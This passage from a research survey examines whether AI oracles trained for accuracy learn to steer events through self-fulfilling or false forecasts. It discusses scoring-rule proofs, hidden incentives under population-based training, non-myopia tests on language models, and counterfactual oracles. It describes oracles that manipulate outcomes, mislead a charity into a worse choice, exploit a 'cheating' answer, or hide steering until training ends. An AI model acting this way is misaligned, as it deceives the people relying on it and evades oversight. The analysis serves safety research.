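If repeated questioning makes the machine settle on a forecast, that forecast will be self-consistent, but the process doesn't give the machine a goal. The operators may have one. If they keep asking until they get an answer they like and publish only that one, they are choosing which forecast people react to. If they publish every answer, people react to each one as it comes out. For example, Heitzig's founder could ask about her startup every month, hoping for better news, and each answer would make her investors less willing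 to support it.

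## Would ordinary training produce a forecaster that steers?

In 2012, seven years before Demski's story appeared, LessWrong readers argued about whether an oracle would choose its forecasts for their effects. One commenter said that an oracle favours the prediction most likely to be correct, and that a powerful enough oracle can model the effect of issuing each one. The commenter concluded that such an oracle would issue self-fulfilling prophecies "without regard for human values".

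Another commenter replied that this would take an unusual design. The oracle would have to treat its answer as an action, estimate how accurate each possible answer would be if given, and give the most accurate one. A more likely design would estimate what is going to happen and report the estimate, without considering the effect of reporting it. An oracle that compared its answers would also need a powerful predictor as one of its parts, and an engineer who wanted predictions could just use that part. The commenter admitted that this last argument was speculative.

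Someone else doubted that the unusual design was necessary, because an oracle's behaviour is part of the world and a general-purpose predictor would have plenty of data about it. The sceptic then conceded that a predictor used by much of society would certainly face questions whose answers depended on its own predictions. If its record already contained self-fulfilling prophecies, it might also expect to keep making them indefinitely. Bunthut's example of the metal box works in much the same way.

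In *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape*, a commenter made the sceptical case more firmly, arguing that an AI without a planning module won't develop one on its own, and that without one it computes predictions but doesn't search among them. That is a good argument about software whose parts engineers write by hand. But a neural network acquires its methods during training, and whether planning is one of them depends on what the training favours, not on anyone's decision.

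### Alice, Bob and a retraction

The post *Predictors as Agents* argues that training for accuracy alone could produce a system that plans. In its example, a predictor connected to a video camera in an AI laboratory learns to forecast what the camera will see. The staff consult it about research and hiring, so its forecasts affect what the camera sees later.

Two colleagues at the laboratory, Alice and Bob, each suspect the other of plotting. Bob checks what the predictor expects Alice to do. If it predicts that she will publicly denounce him, he takes this as proof and spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he decides he was wrong about her and makes peace, and she supports him. The post concluded that the predictor would choose whichever outcome was easier to predict.

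The post now opens with a notice from its author saying that this argument is wrong. Suppose the predictor picks its forecasts at random according to its own probabilities, which are 70% for a feud and 30% for a reconciliation. Over many such quarrels, the following happens:

1. The predictor forecasts a feud in 70% of the quarrels, and a feud follows. It forecasts a reconciliation in the other 30%, and a reconciliation follows.
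2. The new training data therefore contain 70% feuds and 30% reconciliations.
3. Training adjusts the predictor's probabilities to match those shares, which they already do.

Data about feuds or reconciliations improve the predictor's account of the outcome they describe, but they don't change how often it forecasts each outcome, even if reconciliations are easier to predict in detail.

A common way of training such models penalises them by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Each feud then pushes the predicted 70% up with a force proportional to 1/0.7, and each reconciliation pushes it down with a force proportional to 1/0.3. Because feuds make up 70% of the data, the two forces average 0.7 × 1/0.7 and 0.3 × 1/0.3, which both equal 1, so they cancel. They also cancel at any other split, and nothing pulls the predictor towards the outcome on which it would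 score better.

After the retraction, the predictor no longer has a reason to favor one outcome, but its forecast still determines whether Alice and Bob fall out. The author expects the weight on each self-consistent forecast to depend on the learning method's biases, with simpler forecasts getting more, and accepts that the results might look strange.

Chance could also change the shares. If developers retrained the predictor each time on a small batch of recent quarrels, the 70% share of feuds would drift up and down until either all quarrels or none became feuds. Starting from 70%, about 70% of such histories would end with all feuds. With a predictor that always published its most likely forecast, every quarrel would become a feud immediately. In Demski's similar example, a person cooks more often because the machine predicts it.

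The argument in the retraction also holds only if every forecast comes true. Suppose 5% of predicted feuds end in reconciliation, while only 1% of predicted reconciliations end in a feud. After one round, feuds make up 66.8% of the data instead of 70%. If the predictor matches the latest data each round, it forecasts feuds in 45% of quarrels after ten rounds and 19% after fifty, and the share settles at about 17%. The more reliable forecast becomes more common, as it did in Kosoy's example with outcomes A and B, even though the training never compared the two scores. The original post was therefore partly right about where a predictor might end up, but wrong about why.

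### Three ways to train the same oracle

An invented example shows how much the training method matters. An oracle forecasts the chance that a town's filling stations will run dry over a holiday weekend. If it publishes nothing, the chance is 30%. If it publishes a forecast, nervous drivers fill up early, and the chance becomes 20% plus half the published figure. The only forecast that remains accurate once published is 40%.

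| How developers train the oracle | Forecast it publishes | Chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On weekends before it had readers | 30% | 35% | 0.23 |
| On weekends its own forecasts influenced, over and over | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| By rewarding it for accuracy | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |

**Fixed past data.** In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes calls this kind of learning "postdiction", because the system guesses something that has already happened. The language model GPT-3, for example, learned by guessing the next word of texts that people had probably written years earlier. The next word was already fixed, so training did not reward the model for trying to change it. The oracle in the table learns the 30% rate from old weekends and publishes it. This forecast is five points too low only because it leaves out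 the forecast's effect on readers.

That assumes it goes on ignoring them. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider a system that has learned from past data to make its forecasts match its beliefs, and whose beliefs correctly include the effect of the forecast. It could settle only on a self-consistent forecast, which here is 40%. They think such an oracle might be safe if there is only one self-consistent forecast and it is harmless, or if a self-consistent forecast picked at random would probably be harmless.

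Developers seldom train only on old data; they also use newer data that the forecasts have influenced. In a retraining cycle like the one in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), the oracle publishes a forecast of 30%, and the observed rate is 35%. After retraining, it publishes 35%, and the rate is 37.5%. As the cycle repeats, its forecasts approach 40%.

Its forecasts become accurate, but its expected error rises from 0.23 to 0.24 because the chance of a shortage is now closer to 50%. A system pursuing a better score would have moved its forecasts the other way. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, doesn't correct for this because, after each outcome, it calculates only how a slightly different forecast would have changed the error if the outcome had stayed the same. With a forecast p and a true chance q, the average adjustment is proportional to p − q,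 which is zero only when the forecast is correct. The calculation leaves out the effect of p on q, an omission Treutlein and Hudson call a stop-gradient.

Byrnes gives an example in which a system's predictions affect the data it learns from. The system learns to predict share prices, and people secretly watch its predictions. They buy when it keeps predicting a rise, which raises the price, and do nothing when it keeps predicting a fall. The system is often wrong about falls and rarely wrong about rises, so it gradually stops predicting falls. Each price is fixed by the time the system learns from it, but people have already acted on the system's earlier predictions. Byrnes suggests telling the system about the purchases so that it can learn why the prices rose.

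A developer who checks accuracy on existing users may still miss such effects. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. An app could then appear accurate because its users follow its advice, and fail when it reaches everyone else. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning about it.

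**Reward for accuracy.** A system that learns from rewards can discover how a forecast affects its score without knowing why. Treutlein and Hudson give as examples policy gradients, which make high-scoring outputs more frequent, and Q-learning, which estimates the score each output will get. In the fuel example, either method could learn to publish 0%. This forecast reassures drivers and lowers the chance of a shortage to 20%. It is false, but its expected error is the lowest of the three. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the forecast with the best score is generally not self-consistent.

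Finnveden objected to Maxwell that grading a machine on what happens after it publishes favours versions that find self-consistent forecasts. This objection applies to both repeated gradient descent and reward, although reward can also favour a false forecast with a better score. Finnveden also imagined a machine that changed at random after each error, and changed more after larger errors. It would tend to stay longest where its errors were smallest, which would have much the same effect as reward.

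Byrnes similarly distinguishes trial and error from backpropagation, which gradient descent uses to trace an error back through a network's calculations. Suppose a system happens to overwrite the correct answer in the computer's memory with its own guess. Trial and error would keep this trick and improve it. Backpropagation traces only the intended calculations, so it is as likely to drop the trick as to keep it. Bengio and colleagues want to guarantee something similar with a training objective that stays the same however one shuffles the consequences of the predictor's published answers.

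The unusual design from the 2012 exchange is now the subject of a research field. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the search for algorithms that perform well on the data their own predictions produce, including some that anticipate how their predictions will change the data. A bank that uses credit forecasts to make loans has an ordinary commercial reason to want an algorithm that anticipates these changes, because customers adjust their finances to suit the forecasting model. An oracle could therefore take its own influence into account because its makers designed it to.

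### Selection among copies

Even developers who use gradient descent may reintroduce the incentive without realising it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with small programs. They call an incentive hidden if a system could improve its performance in some way but learns as though it couldn't. They asked which changes to the training would reveal such an incentive.

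In one test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now but makes the next round easier. An oracle would face the same choice if giving a worse answer now could make its later questions easier.

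Programs that learned by gradient descent alone almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program, regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad guess, although the penalty was unchanged. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both made this more common. Gradient descent adjusts each copy for the current round only, but the replacement step favours copies that have made their own rounds easier.

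Another test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next. The researchers set the programs to learn only from the current reward, so they should have defected. Programs trained with simple learning methods did, but those trained with population-based training often cooperated.

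Q-learning also failed in three of five runs, even without selection among copies. In those runs, the program cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that its previous cooperation had already improved. Cooperating therefore looked about as rewarding as defecting. An oracle that learned this way could credit a forecast for calm conditions that its earlier forecasts had created.

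Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the programs between copies of the environment after each round, so that a different program benefited from each sacrifice. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. But with only ten programs and replacement after every round, the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The same remedy didn't work in a simulated news service. A small neural network predicted which type of article each user would click on and put that type at the top of the page. Seeing a type of article at the top increased a user's interest in it, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps,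 usually only one type of user remained.

Population-based training produced more change than ordinary training at the same level of accuracy, but only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it produced less. A developer who tested a weak version could therefore miss a problem that appears only in a stronger one. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how much real news services change their readers. It does show that how developers select programs can alter what the programs learn, even if the measure of success stays the same.

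A company that trains several forecasters and keeps the one with the best live record is selecting in a similar way. Customers can do the same by dropping forecasters with poor records. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists population-based training and economic competition among the ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence when nobody has trained it to. Hudson also worries about systems that learn to search among possible forecasts, that are built without gradient descent, or that learn from past data and then realise they have influence.

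### Influence it has never practised

A capable model could infer that its forecast can crash a stock even if none of its forecasts had done so before. It may have been trained on accounts of bank runs, and it may have information showing that people consult it. Past data don't determine how it would use this information, as Hubinger and colleagues noted in their stock example.

Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect ordinary training to produce a forecaster that reports its honest estimates instead of maximising its score. Both approaches require estimating the probabilities, but maximising the score also requires calculating which answer would score highest. During training, the honest answer always scores highest, so the extra calculation doesn't improve the forecaster's score, and a learning method that favours simple solutions would leave it out.

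More ambitious aims fit the same data. A system might maximise its total accuracy over every question it ever answers, which would give it a reason to attract many easy ones. Or it might minimise its total error, and so do best if people stopped asking questions. Hudson and Treutlein think it at least plausible that training would normally produce a system that treats each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee it. Even such a system could try to make an earlier forecast come true if it judged accuracy by the actual outcome and later had a chance to influence that outcome.

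In an earlier post, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes worried that a system built to fill in missing parts of a file might start giving manipulative answers once it could interact with people. A commenter replied that gradient descent would discourage any strategy that made the current prediction worse, even if it made later ones easier, and no matter how abstract the reasoning behind it was.

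Other commenters on LessWrong have argued about whether training would produce a system that behaves well until training ends and only then steers. Such a system would fit the training data perfectly, but so would one that crashed afterwards, and nobody expects training to produce that. To reach the steering one, gradient descent would probably have to pass through clumsier versions that sometimes steered too early, lost accuracy and got corrected. The reply is that a clumsy version might not try to steer at all until it could recognise when its training was over.

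Training is most likely to correct steering that makes forecasts less accurate. At Merton's bank, forecasts of 5% and 95% are equally accurate once published, so an oracle that favoured 95% would make no extra errors for training to correct. An oracle trained only on old data would never have faced that choice, and its preference could be an accident that nobody had encouraged or tested.

### Looking for it in language models

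Language models would be the obvious systems to test, but it is hard to say what would count as steering. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, by one of the 2020 paper's authors, proposes running that paper's prisoner's dilemma on them. A consequence-blind system ignores the effects of its answers when choosing them, and the author expects models trained only to predict text to be consequence-blind. They might still fail the test by imitating people, who do plan ahead.

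The test was designed for learning methods, so using it on a finished model would require telling the model what to maximise. If this were done with a written instruction, a failure might depend on the wording. The author would prefer to train the model further with rewards for the current round alone, and would treat a failure after that as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous system, but reported no results. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

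Murphy and co-workers ran an early experiment on a related question, whether a language model would sacrifice accuracy on the next word to make later words easier to predict. They expected this of models that developers had trained further on whole answers. *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* discusses a follow-up in which a model chooses between two phrases labelled A and B, one of them obscene. Some prompts would lead the model to repeat the whole phrase after the letter, and others wouldn't. If the model avoided the obscene option more with prompts that led it to repeat the phrase, it might be sacrificing accuracy on the letter.

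One critic objected that a model predicting only the next word could behave the same way, because a letter that leads to unlikely words is itself less likely. Another commenter, Gwern, tried something simpler with GPT-3. Given a description of an orange predator from India, the model favored "a" over "an" as the next word, which fits "a tiger". For a clever orange ape from Indonesia, it was split 55 to 45 between the two, and it wrote "orangutan" after either one. Gwern concluded that the model took later words into account. The experimenters agreed, but pointed out that this helped it predict the next word, so it wasn't sacrificing accuracy on that word.

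That distinction also applies to oracles. An oracle can forecast a bank run months ahead without choosing its answer for the effects the answer will have. A third commenter doubted that trade-offs between words in a sentence reveal much about behaviour on the timescale of real events.

A test of a model's knowledge can show whether it has the information it would need to steer events. The Situational Awareness Dataset, on Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* page, tests what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. Its 16 groups of tasks fall into seven categories, including influence. A model that did badly would be unlikely to steer by working out its effect on readers, though it could still drift into self-fulfilling forecasts through retraining. A high score would not show whether the model used what it knew.

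A more direct test would give a model the version of the bank example in which a forecast of failure scores better, and ask it which probability to publish. Researchers could ask again after rewarding the model for accuracy on other forecasts that affected their own outcomes. They would also need to test a version in which the bank's survival is more predictable than its failure, to distinguish a preference for certainty from a preference for bad news.

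## Does scoring for accuracy reward self-fulfilling forecasts?

If training does produce an oracle that looks for the best-scoring forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the oracle will usually publish a false forecast when people respond smoothly to forecasts. The reward-trained oracle in the fuel example also published a false forecast. Most of the stories assume instead that the oracle would publish a forecast that comes true.

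### Why a false forecast can score best

In an invented example, an oracle forecasts whether a music festival will sell out. People hurry to buy tickets when they expect them to run out, so if the oracle publishes a chance p of a sell-out, the true chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent forecast is 60%, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

The formula for expected squared error, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), multiplies out to p² − 2pq + q. Replacing the true chance q with 0.3 + 0.5p gives

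p² − 2p(0.3 + 0.5p) + 0.3 + 0.5p = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The squared terms cancel, so the error falls steadily as the forecast rises, from 0.24 at 60% to 0.20 at 100%. An oracle that optimizes its score would therefore publish 100%, although this raises the true chance only to 80%. Overstating the chance by 20 points adds 0.04 to the error, but the uncertainty term, q(1 − q), drops from 0.24 to 0.16.

A gambler who holds many contracts that each pay $1 if the festival sells out could be in a similar position. The gambler may be willing to pay slightly too much for one more contract if the purchase raises the public odds and so sells more tickets, because that makes the other contracts more valuable.

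Replacing squared error with another proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any proper rule that allows no ties with the honest forecast, and any forecast between 0% and 100%, some response function makes that forecast the only self-consistent one but lets a false one score better. The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes exactly true. An oracle scored by squared error would prefer 90% to 60% there, because 90% leaves less doubt about the outcome. If instead only 60% comes exactly true, and a forecast of 90% makes the chance 89.9%, the error worsens the expected score so little that the oracle still prefers 90%.

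They also prove that for a smooth response function drawn at random from a broad class of distributions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is 0% or 100%. With two outcomes, the only exceptions are when the response function is exactly flat at that forecast, or when a little more certainty there gains nothing, which for squared error happens at 50%. A randomly drawn curve has practically no chance of meeting either condition.

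Real response functions may often meet the flatness condition, though, because many people react only when a forecast crosses a cut-off, as the depositors and the school counsellors did.

The size of the misstatement depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast. Suppose each extra point in the festival forecast raised the true chance by a fifth of a point instead of half a point, and a forecast of 60% still produced a true chance of 60%. The best-scoring forecast would then be about 63%, and the true chance about 61%. Compared with forecasting 60%, this would reduce the oracle's expected error by less than 0.001, a difference its training might never pick up.

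The scoring rule also affects how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the true chance. Under the logarithmic penalty used to train language models, a forecast of 100% gets an infinite penalty if the event doesn't happen. An oracle scored this way would publish about 82% for the original festival, making the true chance 71%. If adding a point to the forecast changes the true chance by at most half a point, the best-scoring forecast can be off by at most about 11 points under the logarithmic penalty and 25 under squared error.

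### Could a different scoring rule make honesty pay?

For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can, in theory, keep the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as its designers like, if they know the most that raising the forecast by one percentage point can move the true chance. The rule's penalty for misstatement rises exponentially along the scale from 0% to 100%.

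This rule could keep the festival forecast within one point of the truth only if it penalised a small misstatement about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well near 67% but learn very little near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any scoring rule with such a guarantee, the penalties for misstatement vary exponentially.

The exponential rule also favours the highest self-consistent forecast, or the lowest if its designers reverse it. A simpler rule shows how a score can be proper and still reward a particular outcome. It uses ordinary squared error and adds a one-point bonus whenever Merton's bank survives. If the forecast can't affect the bank's survival, it can't affect the bonus, so an honest forecast still scores best. If the forecast does affect survival, 5% and 95% would score equally without the bonus, and the bonus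 makes 5% score higher. But a bonus for failure would be just as proper, so someone would have to choose the right outcome to reward for every question, which oracles were supposed to make unnecessary.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. They also show that the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the oracle's influence when that influence is small.

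Geometry helps explain why. Forecasts over two outcomes lie on a line, and forecasts over three fill a triangle. Contour lines on the triangle connect forecasts that would score equally well if they were accurate, like lines of equal height on a map. The score an oracle loses by misstating the truth along a contour, compared with what it can gain by changing the outcome, depends on how sharply the contour bends. Keeping all errors tiny would require every contour to be a tiny loop, but the contours all surround the same low point, so those further out have to be large.

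Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations in which forecasts covered five possible outcomes and were scored by squared error. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them, abandoning the rest after two minutes each. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 away from the true probabilities it produced. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven gives about that distance. In a quarter of cases, the distance was more than 0.138.

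Errors were larger when the self-consistent forecast was lopsided (a correlation of 0.41) and when the forecast had more influence (0.31). The researchers call errors of more than 5–10% common in this toy setting. But they chose the strength of the influence themselves, so we can't tell from the simulations how far a real oracle would depart from the truth.

### Lies about the option nobody takes

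Someone who wants advice might ask the oracle what would follow from each of their options. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that this can make honest forecasting possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. A single forecast of Covid-19 cases might always be wrong because officials react to it. The oracle can avoid this by giving separate forecasts for what happens if they impose social distancing and if they don't.

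But scoring such forecasts for accuracy can reward lies. Suppose a charity can run either of two appeals. Appeal A has a 50% chance of reaching its target, and appeal B has a 25% chance. The charity runs whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle is honest, the charity runs A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the oracle forecasts 20% for A and 25% for B, the charity runs B, and the expected squared error is about 0.19. The forecast for B is accurate, and nobody tests the false forecast for A because the charity doesn't run that appeal.

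Such an oracle can have a perfect record while steering the charity to the worse option. Hudson concludes that someone who relies on an accuracy-maximising adviser can't count on picking the option they prefer. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can solve this in general, because for some ways of turning forecasts into decisions, even the forecast for the chosen option will be false.

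They suggest taking the reward for certainty out of the score. Subtracting the uncertainty term leaves only the penalty for misstating the chance. Nobody knows the true chance, but it is possible to estimate this penalty without bias from just two independent events that received the same forecast. For two festivals with forecast p, the penalty would be:

- (1 − p)² if both sell out
- p² if neither does
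- −p(1 − p) if only one does

If the oracle publishes 100%, each festival has an 80% chance of selling out. The oracle receives a penalty of 1 if neither sells out, which has a 4% chance, and no penalty otherwise, so its expected penalty is 0.04. If it publishes 60%, its expected penalty across the three possible results is exactly zero. An honest forecast now scores best, and the oracle no longer gains by making sales more certain.

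This could work for festivals, or for similar banks in separate towns, but a presidential election has no independent counterpart. The approach also doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast the oracle publishes. In the version of the bank example where panic makes failure 99% likely, forecasts of 5% and 99% would both have an expected penalty of zero, so the oracle would no longer have a reason to prefer 99% but would have no reason to avoid it.

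### Judging a forecast by the events that followed it

Some other definitions of a good forecast do lead to self-consistent forecasts. Like gradient descent in the fuel example, they leave out the effect that a different forecast would have had on the outcome.

No-regret learning is a related method for systems that make many forecasts. Regret is the gap between the system's score and the expected score of the best forecasts for the same events. If an oracle publishes 100% for many festivals and 80% of them sell out, a forecast of 80% for the same festivals would have had an expected error of 0.16 instead of 0.20, so regret grows by 0.04 per festival. Only a forecast of 60% causes no regret. Treutlein and Hudson prove, under some technical conditions, that a system's average regret shrinks to zero exactly when its average misstatement does. Some researchers instead define regret to include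 the events that a different forecast would have caused, and by that definition the oracle should publish 100%.

Dividing the influence among many forecasters has a similar effect. Treutlein and Hudson describe a simplified prediction market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts and scores each trader for accuracy. If one trader controlled the festival market, the market would publish 100%. With two equally weighted traders, each doing the best it can given the other's forecast, it would publish 70%. With ten it would publish about 61%, and with a hundred about 60.1%. A trader with little weight can hardly affect ticket sales, so it does best by predicting them. Dividing the influence doesn't help if one trader dominates the market or if the hundred traders act together.

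Treutlein and Hudson consider such systems safer than oracles that seek the best score, because the systems report what they believe and don't choose among self-consistent forecasts to serve a goal. They could still settle on a bad forecast, even judged on accuracy alone. In Perdomo's example, the forecasts around 50% matched the outcomes on average but had the worst error available.

### Armstrong's four oracles

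Armstrong compared several of these approaches in a simulation. In each round, an oracle publishes a number between −5 and 5. The outcome is a random number whose average and spread depend on the forecast, and the penalty is the squared error. The average outcome equals the forecast at two values, −2 and 4. The typical error is 1 for a forecast of −2 and 4 for a forecast of 4. Armstrong also included a "cheating" answer at 2.5 that always gets a perfect score, which represents hacking the scoring system or tricking the people who use it.

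| Oracle | How it learns | Forecast it settles on | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to its influence | Publishes the average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Restricted | Tries 11 whole numbers, then keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| Less restricted | Tries 101 numbers, 0.1 apart, then keeps the best | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
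| Counterfactual | Learns only from rounds in which nobody sees its forecast | 1 | 0 in those rounds, apart from random noise |

Armstrong ran the blind oracle 1,000 times, for 10,000 rounds each. It never settled on −2, the more accurate of the two self-consistent forecasts, because near that point the average outcome moves twice as far as the forecast. Small errors therefore grow near −2, while near 4 they shrink. The runs that reached −5 stayed there only because Armstrong allowed no lower forecast, just as the perverse donor's predictions stopped at £0. In both cases, the oracle's errors were smaller early on than after it finished learning.

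The two oracles that looked for a good score spent 1,000 rounds trying every forecast on their lists, then repeated the best one. For the restricted oracle, −2 and −3 scored equally well. A forecast of −2 is right on average but has an error of about 1 because of random noise, while a forecast of −3 always leads to an outcome of −4. So about half the time, this oracle settled on −3, which was certain to be wrong. Without the cheating answer, the less restricted oracle would have chosen −2.5, which always leads to −3. That forecast is also false, but its error is only 0.25, so it scores better than both self-consistent forecasts.

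The restricted oracle avoided cheating only because its list didn't include 2.5. In a real system, designers might not recognise a cheating answer, so a short list would only make it less likely that they had included one. The simulation shows that a wider search can lead to a better score and a worse result, but it doesn't show that real oracles would have a cheating answer to find, because Armstrong put this one in the simulation by hand.

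The counterfactual oracle learned from the rounds, about one in ten, in which Armstrong's program replaced its forecast with zero. The outcome in those rounds averaged 1, and the oracle's estimate quickly approached that average. A self-fulfilling forecast couldn't help the oracle there, because a forecast can influence the outcome only if it is published. The oracle's estimate doesn't predict the outcome of the other rounds, which averages 2 when the program publishes a 1.

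### Which stories change?

Several of the stories hold up because the forecast makes its own outcome certain. If a forecast of zero is certain to bankrupt a company, or the perverse donor is certain to give nothing after a prediction of £0, the error is zero and no false forecast can score better. The same would be true of the coded profit forecast if the new AI earned exactly the predicted amount.

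The reasoning in the story where an oracle could forecast either a rise or a fall in share prices may also hold. A yes-or-no event becomes more certain as its chance approaches 0% or 100%, but a share price can be just as uncertain at $60 as at $40. If the forecast moves the average price without affecting how widely the price varies, the expected squared error is smallest when the forecast equals the average price it causes. The oracle would then forecast honestly and, as in the original story, have no reason to prefer either a rise or a fall.

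In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the self-consistent forecasts were 10%, 60% and 90%, and 10% and 90% tied for the best score among them. That comparison left out false forecasts. Publishing 0% makes the chance of a run 8.1%, with an expected squared error of 0.081. Publishing 100% makes it 94.6%, with an error of 0.054. An oracle free to publish any number would therefore announce that a run was certain, which would make a run more likely than any of the self-consistent forecasts would.

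The possibility of false forecasts also weakens two reasons for reassurance. Forecasts of disaster would often prove false because people would act to prevent them, but this may not deter an oracle that will accept some inaccuracy in return for more certainty. Restricting an oracle to questions with a single, harmless self-consistent forecast may not be enough either. The festival has only one such forecast, and the oracle still wouldn't publish it.

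On the other hand, false forecasts are easier to catch. An oracle that steers with self-consistent forecasts can have a flawless record, but one that publishes 100% for every festival will be wrong for about a fifth of them. The chance of ten festivals in a row selling out is about 11%, so its customers would probably notice soon.

Ticket buyers could learn to correct for the exaggeration. If they read "100%" as 80%, the chance of selling out would fall to 70%. If they then read it as 70%, the chance would fall to 65%, and further corrections would bring it down to 60%. Publishing 100% would then have an expected error of 0.40, so exaggerating would no longer improve the score. The theorems assume a fixed response function, which is more realistic for a warning about a single bank than for a forecast that people see every week.

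## Which designs would stop an oracle from steering?

An oracle can gain by steering only if its score depends on events that its forecasts can change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to break that link by hiding some of the oracle's answers and scoring only those. They call the design a counterfactual oracle, and it works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle answers.
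2. A random draw hides a small share of the answers from everyone.
3. If the draw hides an answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
4. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.

A counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't improve its score by influencing readers. In the version of the bank example where panic makes failure 99% likely, an oracle scored on what happens after publication does best by forecasting 99%. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when depositors have read nothing and the chance of failure is 5%. A forecast of 99% would then have an expected squared error of about 0.93, against 0.0475 for a forecast of 5%, so it answers 5%. That forecast is also accurate when depositors read it.

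The same reasoning applies to several other stories. A forecast that a $50 share will be worthless would be off by about $50 whenever the draw hid it. If nobody made a prediction, the perverse donor would hand over the first cheque, so the oracle would predict £1,000,000 and the charity would get £999,999.

Armstrong and O'Rourke model a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, aims to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade people to release it. Even this oracle has no reason to give that answer, because it shuts down with a score of zero before anyone reads the answer. But the argument requires a scoring system that the oracle can't tamper with.

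A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for influencing events, but its forecasts still influence them. In the nearly even election, it would give candidate A a 69% chance, and bandwagon voters who read this forecast would make A almost certain to win.

### The profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the oracle's forecast, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second makes 24, and so on down to zero. If investors and consumers read the forecast, the company makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of the profit the oracle forecast. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from the forecasts that nobody read.

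| Profit if nobody reads a forecast | Oracle's forecast | Profit after people read it | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast is safe, but its forecast is wrong once people read it. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 with no published forecast, and publishing one changes the profit to 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. If the oracle's forecast of 6 is published, the company makes 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead would raise the profit to about 8.9. Only a forecast of 10.5 would match the profit after publication. In Armstrong's simulation of four oracles, the network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

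How much this matters depends on how readers use the answer. Every profit in the test comes out 30% higher than the forecast, so an investor who only needed to know which company would earn the most would still be right, but a lender who needed the amount would be misled.

A warning often needs to describe what would happen if nobody read it. An engineer who asks whether a bridge will fail this winter wants to know what will happen if nobody repairs it. A navigation service, however, needs to account for how drivers respond to its forecasts. If it ignored their response, it would keep sending drivers to roads that were empty only because it hadn't yet recommended them.

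Hiding answers also limits what people can ask. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work and the draw hides the answer, doctors have to test the treatment anyway, or the oracle learns nothing. Hudson and Treutlein add that this way of training is slow and expensive. If the draw hides one answer in twenty, collecting 1,000 training examples takes 20,000 questions, 1,000 of which go unanswered. If the questions are about next year's profits, each example also takes a year to collect.

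### Asking again

The people who got no answer will probably want one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might foresee this and forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein expect users to ask again anyway, perhaps in different words, and the oracle would then learn from events that its own answers had influenced. Answers to related questions could also reveal the hidden answer.

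Suppose users of the company oracle ask again after half of the hidden answers and always get to read the second reply. For the company that earns a profit of 6 when nobody reads the forecast, half of the training examples show a profit of 6, and the rest show the profit that a published forecast causes. The oracle would settle on a forecast of about 7.3. If users always asked again, it would settle on 10.5.

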